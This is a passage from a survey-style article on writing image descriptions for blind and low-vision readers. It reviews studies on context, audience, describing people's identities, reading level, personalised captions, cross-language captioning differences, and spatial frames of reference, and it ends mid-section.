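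These findings are better evidence of the range of things people want than of how common each preference is. Stangl, Morris and Gurari listed a type of content for a source if even one participant thought it important, and they chose not to report numbers. None of the participants had ever used a dating site, so their answers about tattoos and hair colour are guesses. The images also differed from source to source, so people may have asked about damage in online shops partly because shops show objects, and they might have asked the same about those objects elsewhere.

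A second study, *Going Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Image Descriptions* (Stangl, Verma and colleagues, 2021), dealt with that last problem by keeping the images the same. The researchers again interviewed 28 BLV people, this time using what they call scenarios, each of which combines the source of an image with the reader's reason for looking at it. The five scenarios were choosing a gift on a shopping site, reading a news story about working conditions, following a friend's activities on social media, planning a trip on a travel site, and sharing a photograph of one's own. Each participant was presented with the same five images in all five scenarios, which gave 700 responses.

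People asked for different details about the same image depending on the scenario. Gift buyers asked about objects they could purchase, such as the style of the furniture. Readers of the news story asked what people were doing and what the workplace was like, and travellers wanted to know about geography and landscape. Social media users were interested in the poster's intentions, which the picture may not show. People wanted some details in every scenario, such as who the people in the image are and what type of place it shows. The researchers suggest that these shared details could form a "minimum viable description", to which a writer adds whatever the scenario requires, such as hair colour, which people wanted in only one scenario.

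The minimum description of the park photograph would cover the park, its name and anyone in it. A travel site might also describe the landscape, and the article on sculpture would still need a description of the sculpture.

People also ask different questions about images in different settings. In *Context-VQA* (Naik, 2023), a dataset of questions about images on different types of website, people asked twice as many "Where?" questions as average when the setting was travel. Blind people who use descriptions to find their way on foot have different needs again, which *How Blind and Low-Vision Individuals Prefer Large Vision-Language Model-Generated Scene Descriptions* (2025) studied with eight participants.

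### Systems that use the context

If context improves descriptions, a VLM should write better ones when it receives the context along with the image. On the web, this context is often available as text. For *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility*, Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel (2024) built a browser extension that extracts information from the page around an image and passes it to OpenAI's GPT-4V to write alt text. BLV participants found these descriptions more relevant and higher in quality than ones written without the page.

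Blind people use apps such as Be My AI to photograph what is in front of them and hear a description. These photographs have no page around them, and the user's purpose is usually to answer a question they haven't asked yet. In *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People*, Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles (2025) tried to guess that question from what other blind people had asked about similar photographs. For each new photograph, their system finds the four most similar in a collection of 491 earlier ones. It adds the questions people asked about those four to the instructions for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which then describes the new photograph.

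The researchers tested the system on 92 photographs taken by blind people. They knew what each person had asked but did not give the model this question. They compared the description guided by earlier questions with one that the same model wrote without them.

| Result on 92 photographs | With earlier questions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Description answered the person's real question | 76.1% | 63.0% |
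| Judges preferred this description | 54.3% | 20.7% |

In the remaining 25.0% of comparisons, the judges had no preference. The extra context usually made no difference to whether the person got an answer. Both descriptions answered the question in 57 cases and neither did in 21. The difference between 76.1% and 63.0% comes from the other 14 cases, and in nearly all of those only the guided description answered the question. For food, the guided descriptions more often included expiry dates, cooking instructions or nutritional information. When one person asked how much sodium a product contained, the guided description mentioned that no nutritional information was visible, which is useful to someone who can turn the packet over and try again.

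Context did not correct errors of perception. For a thermostat set to 75 degrees, one description gave 77 and the other 73. The judges preferred the unguided description in about a fifth of cases because it was more comprehensive, for example when it mentioned more problems with the photograph's quality.

The researchers themselves marked each description against a question they could read. This is a reasonable way to check whether a description contains the answer, but a weaker test of whether blind users would prefer it, because they also have to listen to the parts that do not answer the question. The photographs came from a dataset first released in 2018, which the model may have encountered in training.

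For news photographs, the relevant context is an article. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Vision* that a picture of officials at a conference table could come from peace negotiations, an economic summit or a crisis meeting. Their system first finds the article that goes with a photograph by searching a collection of news images for a match. One model then describes what is visible. The system selects the passages of the article closest in meaning to this description, adds the article's opening and closing sentences, and gives all of this to a language model that never sees the photograph. That model writes a caption of 300 to 350 words, with instructions to take 70% of it from the article and 30% from the visible scene.

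Access to the article helped every model in the comparison. CIDEr rose from 0.0282 to 0.0565 for Qwen and from 0.0111 to 0.0184 for Gemma, both general-purpose models. Nguyen and colleagues' own system scored 0.195 on the same test images, which is much higher but still low, and they warn that it may introduce details that appear in neither the image nor the article. If the search returns the wrong article, the caption could fluently describe the wrong meeting and name real people.

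The mixture of 70% and 30% also makes it unclear who the text is for. A sighted reader of the article doesn't need the visual part, and a blind reader of the article would hear the news twice. The text would suit a blind person who finds the photograph in an archive, without its article. That is a real use, and the researchers mention digital archives as an application. But a score on this task would be poor evidence of how well a system writes alt text for a newspaper's website.

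### Could one exhaustive description serve every page?

If blind readers like longer descriptions, perhaps a writer could avoid the problem of context by describing everything. One long description of the park would cover the gazebo, the sculpture and the trees, and a writer could use it unchanged in any article. Some readers want this. One person whom Stangl, Morris and Gurari interviewed said, "I'd rather be on sensory overload." Some participants also saw this as a matter of fairness, since sighted people get the whole image and choose what to look at.

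The preference for length in the Wikipedia experiment gives this idea only limited support. The longest of the 272 descriptions had 541 characters, or perhaps 90 words, and the average was about 25 words. The finding that several sentences are often better than a short phrase therefore doesn't extend to the 136-word descriptions in DOCCI, let alone to a text that tries to cover everything. The BLV participants also gave higher overall ratings to descriptions they judged to have less irrelevant information, with a correlation of 0.33. Readers seem to have liked additional detail when it was relevant to the article.

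Extra detail also takes time to hear. A screen reader speaks the words in order, so a listener has to wait for the part about the sculpture, while a sighted reader can look straight at it in the photograph. Another of the 2020 participants had loved very detailed descriptions when she was younger but no longer had time for them, and didn't need to know "that a bird was flying over the people". Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues similarly criticise current apps because users have to go through irrelevant details before reaching the information they probably want.

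A more basic problem is that nobody can write the exhaustive description. Readers of an article on bronze casting need to know the sculpture's material and surface, while readers of an article on roofs may need the number of panels in the gazebo's dome. Someone buying a second-hand gazebo would want to know about scratches, and people who knew the town might want the name of the park. A writer who did not know where the photograph would appear would have to describe every object in the finest detail any reader could need, and include facts from outside the picture. Writers can always add more detail, but they have to stop somewhere, and they need some idea of the reader to decide where.

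The best order for the details also depends on the page. "A gazebo in a park, with a sculpture in front of it" and "A sculpture on a pedestal, with a gazebo behind it" contain almost the same facts. The first would suit the article on gazebos and the second the article on sculpture, because each begins with the object that explains why the photograph is there. A single description can begin with only one of these objects, so it would not suit both articles equally well.

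The best form of the proposal drops the single fixed text. Stangl, Morris and Gurari's participants wanted to be able to ask for descriptions on demand, and the researchers suggest letting users choose how much content to hear. A system could begin with a short description suited to the page and answer questions about everything else, so that users get only as much detail as they want. A long general description also makes sense as a fallback when nobody knows where an image will appear, as with a photograph that anyone may download from a public library. The editors of the article on sculpture know where the image will appear, so they can put the sculpture first.

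## Who the description is for

The editors of an article on sculpture know where their photograph will appear, but they don't know who will read the page. Suppose a pharmacy's website has a photograph of its entrance under "Find us", showing a green sign, a step up to the door and a motorcycle on the pavement. Customers can need different information from this same image on the same page. A blind customer who has walked there for years may only want to know that the sign is new, while one coming for the first time needs to know about the step and the motorcycle. A wheelchair user who can see the photograph may still want to know how high the step is.

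Audience here covers what a description's readers can see, what they already know and what they must do next. The two blind customers differ in what they know. The newcomer and the wheelchair user, who both have to get through the same door, differ in what they can see. The last of these factors overlaps with the purposes discussed above, but people with the same purpose can still need different descriptions.

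### Descriptions for blind pedestrians

*How Blind and Low-Vision Individuals Prefer Large Vision-Language Model-Generated Scene Descriptions* is a study from KAIST, a South Korean university, in which BLV people judged descriptions meant to help them get somewhere on foot. The researchers began with 1,152 photographs of South Korean streets and interiors. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini proposed requests a blind person might make in each scene, such as entering a particular shop, and 24 sighted people removed the implausible ones. Small open models then answered the requests, and GPT-4o mini rewrote their answers to make them more precise.

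In the first round, an interviewer explained a scene and a request to each participant and presented two answers, one from a small model and one from GPT-4o mini. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 5 on five scales.

| What participants rated | Average | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 1.97 | low |
| Content they could not act on | 2.09 | low |
| Sufficiency of the information | 3.65 | high |
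| Conciseness | 3.11 | high |
| Overall quality | 3.87 | high |

These averages look encouraging, but they come from participants who only imagined the streets, because the researchers thought a test on real streets would be too dangerous. The researchers also removed answers that contained invented details before the interviews, so the low score for fear applies to fairly accurate descriptions. Participants also often disagreed. When the researchers gave the same questions to three pairs of participants, the pairs agreed on 22.2%, 41.2% and 37.5% of the ratings.

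Eight people took part in the study. The table of participants in the original paper lists six in the first round and four in the second, with two taking part in both. The revised paper, *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2025), is inconsistent about the number. Its main text gives six participants for the first round, while its appendix refers to "all eight".

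Several participants wanted every answer to follow the same order, with a short overview of the scene before the details. They also wanted concrete directions and distances, although one preferred distances in steps and another in metres. Two participants, who had begun to lose their sight at 16 and 20, later than anyone else in the group, liked hearing about colours because it helped them imagine the scene. The others thought colour was irrelevant. Participants also disliked general warnings such as "Watch out for cars or pedestrians", which GPT-4o mini tended to add. This may be why most of them preferred the small models' answers to the rewritten ones.

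For the second round, Kim and colleagues wrote a template that gave the scene first, then the main obstacles, then the actions to take. They report that participants strongly preferred it. Four people each compared three pairs, and the percentages in the original paper work out to eight of twelve choices in its favor. One participant rejected the template all three times because it sounded unnatural. In a separate test between the rounds, two of four participants preferred the old answers to new ones based on the first round's advice. Starting with an overview is probably a sensible default for someone about to walk through a scene, but the evidence for it is weak.

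Participants also disagreed about length. In the first round, all six favoured concise answers, whereas the blind readers of Wikipedia descriptions had tended to prefer longer ones. This might be because pedestrians have to remember directions while moving. But when the researchers offered pairs of answers with different amounts of detail, only one of four people chose the shorter answer every time. For one pair, one participant chose the detailed answer because it made them more cautious, and another chose the short one because it was easier to remember.

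### Can sighted people rate descriptions for blind readers?

Kim and colleagues at KAIST wanted ratings of thousands of descriptions, far too many to ask of a few blind participants, so they had 25 sighted people rate 2,112 answers, with two or three raters for each. Sighted people could not judge how frightening or usable a description would be for a blind person, so the researchers replaced those two scales. Raters instead used the photograph to check whether directions and distances were correct, whether the answer was safe, and whether it contained invented or confused content. They also judged sufficiency, conciseness and overall quality, as the blind participants had done.

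Sighted raters are the right people to check answers against the photograph. A blind person at home cannot tell whether a signpost is in the ten o'clock direction, and the sighted raters found invented or confused content in nearly 1,000 answers.

Sighted ratings are much less obviously suitable for the other three scales. The correlation between sufficiency and overall quality was 0.85 among sighted raters, who seem to have more or less equated a good description with a complete one, and 0.33 among blind participants. Some of this gap may come from the materials, because the two groups rated different sets of answers and the blind participants never heard the worst ones. In a fairer test, Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues gave both groups the same descriptions of Wikipedia images, and the groups broadly agreed except about length. Sighted ratings can therefore show that a description is accurate,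 and give a rough idea of whether a blind person would like it. Kim and colleagues went on to train an automatic scorer partly on this dataset, and any sighted assumptions about what is enough, or too long, may have passed into it.

### Describing people

The person in a photograph also has an interest in how a description presents them. *It's Complicated* (Bennett, Gleason and colleagues, 2021) gives several descriptions of one photograph of someone in a mask walking down a street with one hand on a cane. The name "Leila" may be enough for people who know the person, while a description for strangers could begin "A Black, disabled, non-binary person", if Leila uses those words. A describer who doesn't know how Leila identifies might write "a person with darker skin". The right wording depends on what the describer knows as well as on what the reader knows.

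The researchers interviewed 25 screen reader users, all of whom were people of colour, non-binary, transgender or more than one of these. Of the 22 who regularly posted photographs of their own, only three regularly mentioned their race, gender and disabilities to people they knew. One of the others explained, "My friends all mostly know what I look like." But 11 said they might include these details in a public post, and 16 said they might if they were speaking about their race, gender or disability.

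As readers, they wanted to know about other people's appearance much more often than they described their own. Nineteen thought this information was especially important when identity was the topic of conversation. One man disagreed with an activist online, and she told him he was behaving like a typical man talking to a woman. He had not known she was a woman, whereas a sighted person could have looked at her profile picture.

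Participants always wanted describers to use the words that the person in the photograph uses. When the describer cannot find out those words, 24 of the 25 participants preferred visible details such as skin tone, hairstyle and clothing to labels for race or gender. Nine of the 11 non-binary and transgender participants said that other people's wrong assumptions about them had seriously affected them.

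Some participants had doubts about this solution. Two thought that sighted describers who make an assumption about someone's identity should pass it on, because otherwise they are withholding information from blind people. Another asked about "medium skin tone": "If you don't have color perception, what does that mean?" Others worried that always mentioning appearance would draw more attention to it than a sighted person would give it. The participants were recruited largely through activist groups, so they had probably thought about these questions more than most screen reader users.

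Organisations also disagree about what a description should include. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) compares the published policies behind Facebook's automatic alt text with the guidelines of two American museums. Facebook's original system chose from a list of concepts, and the company removed 103 of 200 candidates. It removed every word for gender because it reasoned that a photograph cannot establish a person's gender. The general rule at the Cooper Hewitt design museum in New York is that blind people should be told about whatever sighted people can see. Its guidelines recommend describing visible skin tone, and they allow words for gender where gender is "clearly performed and/or verifiable".

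Hanley and colleagues separate three doubts that such policies tend to treat as one. A system may get a label wrong. A photograph may be unable to show what the label describes, as with a person's gender or an invisible disability. And the detail may not matter in this picture, for this reader. Facebook required its system to be about 80% confident before it used a word, and up to 98% for sensitive ones, but a higher threshold only addresses the first doubt. A wheelchair raises little doubt of the first two kinds because it is visible and easy to recognise. Whether to mention it still depends on the photograph and the reader. It may be essential in one picture, but in another it may draw attention to a disability that has nothing to do with why someone shared the photograph.

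People disagree about what a describer may say, as well as about what would help the reader. Those who put access first argue that sighted people see faces and draw conclusions from them, so a describer who leaves appearance out has made a decision on the blind reader's behalf. Others argue that people should be able to say for themselves who they are, without a stranger or a machine announcing it. Describing visible details partly satisfies both sides, since readers can draw their own conclusions as sighted people do. Preferring visible details is a good rule for wording, but the describer still has to choose which ones to include. Hanley and colleagues point out that if a description gives only "person" and "red nail polish", a reader may take the nail polish as a clue to gender.

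A rater who considers only the reader's needs might prefer "a young Korean woman" to "a person with long black hair", even when the first is a guess. Participants in Bennett and colleagues' study disagreed about whether machines should describe people's appearance at all. Six wanted companies to release such features and improve them over time, nine wanted companies to wait, and ten doubted that the features would ever be appropriate.

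### Museum visitors and reading level

An art historian may want a description to name a painting's technique, while a first-time museum visitor may not know the word for it. *CANVAS* (Nagarajan, 2026) had three models each describe the same 50 famous artworks, with the descriptions intended for blind listeners. The prompt asked for two or three vivid sentences without technical jargon, and a synthetic voice read out the results.

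The study measured how hard the texts were to read with the Flesch Reading Ease formula, in which a higher score means an easier text:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

| Model | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9 | 1.63 | 49.95 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28.1 | 1.52 | 49.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1 | 1.72 | 37.35 |

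GPT-5 Mini and Gemini have almost the same score. GPT-5 Mini's longer sentences lower its score by about nine points compared with Gemini's, but its shorter words raise it by about as much. Nagarajan notes that the difference in sentence length could matter to listeners, who cannot go back over a 28-word sentence. The scores also depend on how a program counts syllables, and a second program scored all three models about nine points higher.

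The formula does not account for what a particular reader knows. "Triptych", a painting in three panels, has two syllables and so counts as no harder than "table". All three models used it for Hieronymus Bosch's *The Garden of Earthly Delights*, despite the instruction to avoid jargon. The word is efficient for an art historian, but a newcomer might need the longer "a painting in three panels". For Leonardo's *The Last Supper*, one model named Christ and his disciples, while the other two described figures around a long table without naming them. A reader who knows the Gospels learns a great deal from the names alone.

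Nagarajan's study shows how much the prompt affects what a listener is told. Every description mentioned colour, which the prompt had asked for. Only 16% to 18% used a plain layout word such as "left" or "background", which it had not asked for, although blind listeners need layout to build up a picture of the scene. The KAIST pedestrians who found colour irrelevant would presumably have wanted more about layout and less about colour, at least in the street. Nagarajan did not check the descriptions for accuracy or test them on blind listeners, experts or beginners.

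### Captions that know the reader's family

A model may correctly describe a man in a black suit when the person asking would call him "my brother". In *Contextualized Visual Personalization in Vision-Language Models*, Oh, Yu and colleagues (2026) present CoViP, a method for making descriptions personal in this way. The model receives a record of earlier pictures, each with a short conversation about it, and then has to caption a new picture. Some of the people, animals or objects in the record appear in the new picture, and others only resemble ones that do.

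To score a caption, the researchers gave it to a judge model that saw neither the picture nor the record. The judge answered multiple-choice questions about the earlier conversations. If a question was about someone in the new picture, the caption should have contained the answer. If it was about a lookalike, the correct response was that the answer could not be determined.

| Model | Right answers about one familiar person or thing in the picture | The same, with four | Lookalikes correctly left out (one / four) |
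|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.1% | 32.4% | 96.6% / 97.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.0% | 18.6% | 97.5% / 98.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with CoViP training | 77.4% | 59.7% | 94.8% / 92.8% |

Even a strong commercial model left out most of what it had been told when four familiar people or things appeared together. Training greatly raised the smaller model's scores, though the model also confused lookalikes slightly more often. Some of the gain is unsurprising, because the training rewarded captions that let a judge answer this same kind of question. Oh and colleagues also asked people to compare captions. The raters preferred the trained model's captions for their use of the record, but saw little difference in how well the captions described the new picture.

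A high score on this test does not show that users would want such captions. The conversations and many of the pictures were synthetic, so none of the human judges could be the person whose brother was in the photograph. Captions also score higher for repeating more facts from the record, which the user supplied and already knows. "Your brother, at the station" may be all that someone wants to hear. The researchers reasonably answer that the caption is partly meant to help with other tasks. When the trained model wrote a caption first and then used it to work out when the user had last met the person in the picture, it was right 58.2% of the time, compared with 37.2% without the caption.

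Naming people brings back the question of permission. Facebook's alt text named only people who had agreed to facial recognition, whereas a personal assistant could identify anyone its user had told it about.

### Separate descriptions or a follow-up question

Writing a different description for every kind of reader would be a lot of work, and it is often unnecessary. The Cooper Hewitt museum offers a short and a long description of the same work, and screen readers read out the short one unless the visitor asks for more. Nagarajan proposes something similar for narrated art, with a brief description first and more on layout, technique or history for those who want it. This works when the same beginning suits all readers and they differ only in the further detail they want, as when an art historian asks about technique and a newcomer asks what a triptych is.

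Follow-up questions are less useful when readers cannot tell that anything is missing. Someone who hears "a pharmacy entrance with a green sign" has no reason to ask about a motorcycle on the pavement, and a pedestrian may reach it before thinking to ask. Few people would ask whether the man in the black suit was their brother. In these cases the first answer has to fit the reader. It also has to be right about people, because a later correction doesn't fully undo a wrong guess. One of Bennett and colleagues' participants described having to absorb the machine's version of a photograph, then compare it with the correct one once a sighted person had looked.

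For other differences, the system could ask once and remember the answer. People who prefer steps to metres, or who want to hear about colours, will probably want the same next time. A label such as "blind user" would not reveal these preferences, since the KAIST participants disagreed about both. Averaging people's scores also hides them, as the KAIST researchers did when they built their first dataset. If one person gives a description in steps a 5 and another gives it a 2, the average of 3.5 matches neither person's score.

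The choice between these designs affects what an evaluator should measure. Readers of the intended kind can rate a description written for them. When a short description invites questions, evaluators need to test the whole exchange, including whether people found out what they needed and how many questions they had to ask. If evaluators score only the first reply, a system that deliberately starts with one sentence will look worse than one that says everything at once.

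## Language, culture and differences between describers

The people who write reference texts bring their own knowledge and habits to the image. One photograph shows the back of a street organ, a large mechanical organ on wheels, in a Dutch shopping street. All the Dutch crowd workers who described it called it a street organ, and so did two German workers. The American workers wrote "a yellow truck", "a strange looking wood trailer" and "an unusual looking vehicle". A model that wrote "street organ" would be right but would share almost no words with the American texts.

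*Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, by van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, compares Dutch, German and English descriptions of 1,014 photographs, with five descriptions of each photograph in each language. Americans had an advantage with some pictures. Three of the five American describers recognised a gathering outside a stadium as "tailgating", a custom for which Dutch and German have no word. In each of the seven photographs of American football, at least one Dutch describer mistook the sport for rugby.

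The three groups also had much in common, such as mentioning the ethnicity of non-white people far more often than that of white people. But Dutch, German and English are closely related, and comparing a wider range of languages requires a way of counting what people mention.

### Measuring what each language mentions

Berger and Ponti (2024), in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, made such a comparison with XM3600, a set of 3,600 photographs from around the world with captions in 36 languages. They used 31 of the languages and left out five that machine translation handles poorly. They processed the captions in four steps:

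1. They translated every caption into English with Google's translation service.
2. A program found the nouns and linked them to WordNet, a database that arranges the meanings of English words in a tree, so that "dancer" comes under "person".
3. The researchers marked by hand which of 25 broad categories were visible in each photograph, and discarded mentions of anything else. "A woman standing with her back to the camera", for example, mentions a camera that is not in the picture.
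4. For each photograph and language, they calculated the share of captions that mention a given thing, which they call its salience:

salience = captions in that language that mention the thing / all captions in that language

One photograph shows dancers in Balinese costume. In translation, its captions are:

| Language | Caption | Mentions a person | Mentions a dancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | A dancer in a traditional Balinese costume | yes | yes |
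| Indonesian | Two dancers dressed in traditional Balinese | yes | yes |
| Dutch | Asian traditional costume during a performance | no | no |
| Dutch | Two people in costume for a performance | yes | no |
| Dutch | Traditional Balinese dancers in costumes | yes | yes |

The salience of "person" is 2/2 = 1 in Indonesian and 2/3 in Dutch. For "dancer" it is 1 in Indonesian and 1/3 in Dutch. Two or three captions of one photograph are little evidence, so Berger and Ponti averaged the scores over all the photographs in which a category was visible.

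Animals (average salience 0.693), food (0.669) and people (0.660) scored high in every language, though about three captions in ten left out a visible animal. Bags (0.109) and jewellery (0.070) scored low in every language. Languages differed most over the sky (standard deviation 0.109), followed by plants (0.069) and mountains (0.063), all of which are usually in the background.

Descriptions in languages from neighbouring regions were slightly more likely to mention the same things. Differences in salience had a correlation of 0.34 with geographic distance, which accounts for about 12% of the variation, and 0.26 with genetic distance, meaning how distantly two languages are related.

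Berger and Ponti compared English and Japanese more closely using captions of the COCO photographs. The Japanese captions come from STAIR, a separate set written by about 2,100 Japanese annotators. They mentioned clothing 2.09 times as often as the English captions, body parts 1.51 times and mountains 1.42 times. The English captions mentioned writing implements 2.06 times as often, buildings 1.42 times and furniture 1.39 times.

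### Culture, grammar or instructions?

The best-known cultural explanation of such differences comes from Masuda and Nisbett (2001), in *Attending holistically versus analytically*. They showed Japanese and American participants short animated scenes of a conspicuous fish among smaller fish, rocks and bubbles, and asked them what they had seen. The Japanese participants made about 50% more statements about the background and often began with it, while the Americans began with the conspicuous fish. Masuda and Nisbett attributed this to East Asian traditions that emphasise context and Western ones that emphasise individual objects.

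Berger and Ponti's English–Japanese comparison only partly fits this explanation. Mountains are background, but a shirt is a detail of the person in the foreground, and the buildings that English captions mention more often are also usually background.

Tajima and Duffield (2010), in *Japanese Versus Chinese Differences in Picture Description and Recall*, tested whether grammar could explain the difference instead. A Japanese sentence ends with its main verb, so speakers normally give the setting first, which may lead them to pay more attention to the setting. Chinese usually puts the verb before its object, as English does. Chinese speakers should therefore describe pictures more like English speakers if grammar causes the difference, and like Japanese speakers if East Asian culture does.

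Tajima and Duffield asked 120 people to describe three photographs. On average, Japanese speakers mentioned 15.05 background items, English speakers 7.48 and Chinese speakers 3.43. The Chinese speakers wrote less overall, but they also had the lowest ratio of background to central items. In the published version, *Linguistic versus cultural relativity* (2012), Tajima and Duffield attribute these differences to sentence structure rather than culture.

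The experiment is good evidence against a single East Asian way of describing pictures. It is weaker evidence that grammar explains the differences, because Japan and China differ in many ways besides word order, and the Chinese participants were students living in Japan.

Among the captions Berger and Ponti used, those in COCO were written under instructions to leave out unimportant details. STAIR's rules had no such instruction, so Japanese annotators had less reason to omit a shirt. *Crossmodal-3600* (Thapliyal, Pont-Tuset and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem in its XM3600 dataset by giving annotators in every language the same English guidelines. The gap in clothing was even larger in XM3600, at 3.78 to 1.

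But XM3600 may have few annotators. Berger and Ponti report only two per language, in which case one person's habit of mentioning clothing could look like a national trait. Thapliyal and colleagues, however, describe two independent annotators per image, so the total may be larger. Because neither dataset has the other's main weakness, their agreement makes the difference in clothing more credible than most of the other differences.

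XM3600 may also understate how much captions differ between languages. Its annotators had to read English well, and before writing their own captions they rated machine-generated English captions to learn a common style. Translating captions into English can hide differences too, because something with no English name may be translated with a more general term.

### Differences between two speakers of one language

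People who share a language also describe the same picture differently. Van Miltenburg and his co-authors give the example of a photograph of the Tuileries Garden in Paris. Of the five Dutch workers who described it, one named the garden, one mentioned the Arc de Triomphe, one wrote that it was a square in Paris, and two did not mention the location. No German or American worker identified the place. The Dutch workers as a group knew more about the place, but a single Dutch caption could have been as general as an American one.

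A few captions can't separate differences between languages from differences between individual writers. Suppose, for illustration, that writers of one language mention a visible sky in 40% of their captions and writers of another in 25%, and that each writer decides independently. Two writers of the first language would disagree about mentioning the sky 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). A writer of the first language and a writer of the second would disagree slightly less often, 45% of the time (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25). The difference between the languages appears only in averages over many captions.

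In *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023) tried to separate differences between languages from differences between individuals. They translated XM3600 captions from seven languages into English and counted the distinct objects mentioned in each set of captions. If languages differed only because individuals do, captions from three languages should mention no more distinct objects than the same number of captions from one language.

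The three-language sets mentioned 4.35 objects on average, 46.0% more than the 2.98 in the single-language sets. Some of this gain probably comes from an extra caption, because XM3600 has two English captions for each image, so an English set had at most two captions while a mixed set had three. Ye and colleagues also compared captions written by models, where each set could contain three, and the mixed sets mentioned 21.9% more objects. That is a fairer estimate of the effect of language, although it applies to models rather than people.

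### Do models follow the language of the prompt?

Sabir, Gasper and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models*, asked whether a model describes pictures differently in Japanese and English. OpenAI's GPT-4o described 5,000 COCO photographs in each language, then labelled each of its captions by whether it began with the background or with an object. For one photograph, the English caption began with a motorcycle parked near a beach, while the Japanese one began with the sand and palm trees. The researchers labelled captions written by people in the same way.

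| Captions | Labelled as beginning with the background |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in English | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o, in Japanese | 28.6% |
| People, in English | 12.3% |
| The same English captions, machine-translated into Japanese | 27.5% |
| People, in Japanese | 27.5% |

GPT-4o's captions changed in the expected direction. But machine translation into Japanese was enough to move the English writers' captions to the Japanese figure, although the writers had chosen what to mention in English. The label therefore seems to measure mostly word order, which gives some support to Tajima and Duffield's point about grammar. The change in GPT-4o's captions is poor evidence that a model notices different things when it writes in Japanese.

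The effect was also smaller when people judged the captions. In a sample of 200 photographs, the judge model labelled 29.0% of GPT-4o's Japanese captions as beginning with the background, while three native speakers put the figure at 17.75%. The choice of photographs mattered more than the language. For 1,000 photographs of Japan, 57.6% of English captions and 73.4% of Japanese captions began with the background.

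A model can also copy a community's style of description without having its cultural knowledge. *Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens* (2026) tested six models on images of Bengali culture, in four languages and five Bangla dialects. Giving the models example captions taught them the expected tone and length but did not supply missing facts. By the same reasoning, a model might describe an unusual vehicle in natural Dutch but fail to identify it. Tests of cultural knowledge might catch this, but according to *Toward Socially Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025), they mostly involve recognising objects or answering questions, so they reveal less about what a model mentions when it writes freely.

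### References from one population

The original language of the reference captions can change which model scores highest on a benchmark. Ye and colleagues trained copies of one captioning model on captions from different languages, all translated into English. They then scored each copy against references from each language using SPICE, a metric that compares the objects, attributes and relations in two texts. In the results below, Google's captioning service wrote both the training captions and the references.

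| Training captions from | Score on English references | Score on Japanese references |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.271 | 0.229 |
| Japanese | 0.212 | 0.266 |
| All seven languages | 0.239 | 0.243 |

The English-trained copy of the model scores much higher against English references, and the Japanese-trained copy scores much higher against Japanese ones. Neither result shows that one copy perceives images better than the other. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern with captions written by people.

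Many developers translate English captions because native ones are expensive. Buettner, Emmerson and Kovashka (2025), in *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity*, measured how much this hurts the performance of a model that matches images with texts. They tested the model on captions by native speakers and averaged how often the right match appeared among its top results. Training on native Japanese captions gave a score of 44.7, compared with 38.5 for captions translated from English. The gap was smaller for German, at 38.8 compared with 37.4.

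The researchers acknowledge that some of the Japanese gap may come from bad translation rather than from what people chose to mention. The native training captions also followed the same instructions as the test captions, which would help in any language. But some differences in wording seem real. The Japanese captions mentioned sunglasses 5.6 times as often as the English ones, which agrees with Berger and Ponti's finding about clothing.

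The evidence is mixed on whether translated references mislead evaluators. Thapliyal and colleagues had people compare captions from four models, and checked whether differences in CIDEr scores matched those preferences. In 28 languages, they mostly chose comparisons on which native and translated references disagreed or the scores were close. The correlation in these languages was 0.84 with XM3600's native references and −0.44 with translated COCO references. But when they translated XM3600's own English references into the other languages, the results were about as good as with native references. The COCO references may therefore have failed because their photographs and captions were different, rather than because they were translated.

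All four models were trained on machine-translated English captions, so they had little chance to learn how native speakers describe images. The experiment shows that translated references can rank such models by general quality, but it could not test whether those references would penalise a model that described pictures as Japanese or Dutch people do. Translation is a reasonable way to save money on such rankings, but references for a service meant for Dutch readers should come from people who know the Netherlands.

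Instructions can stop even native writers from recording their own point of view. Van Miltenburg and his co-authors report that Japanese workers who described COCO photographs in another project often called the scenes "foreign" or "overseas", until the organisers changed the guidelines to prevent this. Those words would be odd in a description for American readers, but a Japanese reader might well use them.

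Another option is to pool references from many languages, and Thapliyal and colleagues suggest that the resulting scores might agree better with human judgment. With a mixed pool, a model would at least get credit for "street organ", but it would also get credit for "unusual looking vehicle". A Dutch museum that wanted to know whether a model recognises its exhibits would therefore still need references written by people who recognise them.

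## Spatial viewpoint and assigned roles

Two people who speak the same language and recognise the same objects can still describe a scene differently because they see it from different places or have different things to do there. Researchers use the word "perspective" for both. Spatial perspective affects words such as "left" and "behind", which are true or false only from some point of view. Roles can affect what people mention, so a cook, a security guard and a wheelchair user may each mention different things in the same room. An evaluator can check a spatial answer against the layout of the scene but has no comparable check for roles, so it is much harder to tell whether a role caused the difference between two descriptions.

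### Three frames of reference

A frame of reference is the point of view that determines what directional words mean. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates three with a picture of a car, a ball and a woman. The viewer's frame uses the directions of the camera or the person looking at the picture. The object's own frame uses the front, back and sides of the object, here the car. The listener's frame uses the directions of the person being spoken to, here the woman.

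Suppose the camera points north and the ball is north of the car, so the viewer sees the ball on the car's far side. The woman faces east, so north is on her left, and the car faces west, so north is on its right.

| Frame | Facing | Where the ball is | "The ball is to the left of the car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer's | north | behind the car | false |
| Listener's | east | to the left of the car | true |
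| Car's own | west | to the right of the car | false |

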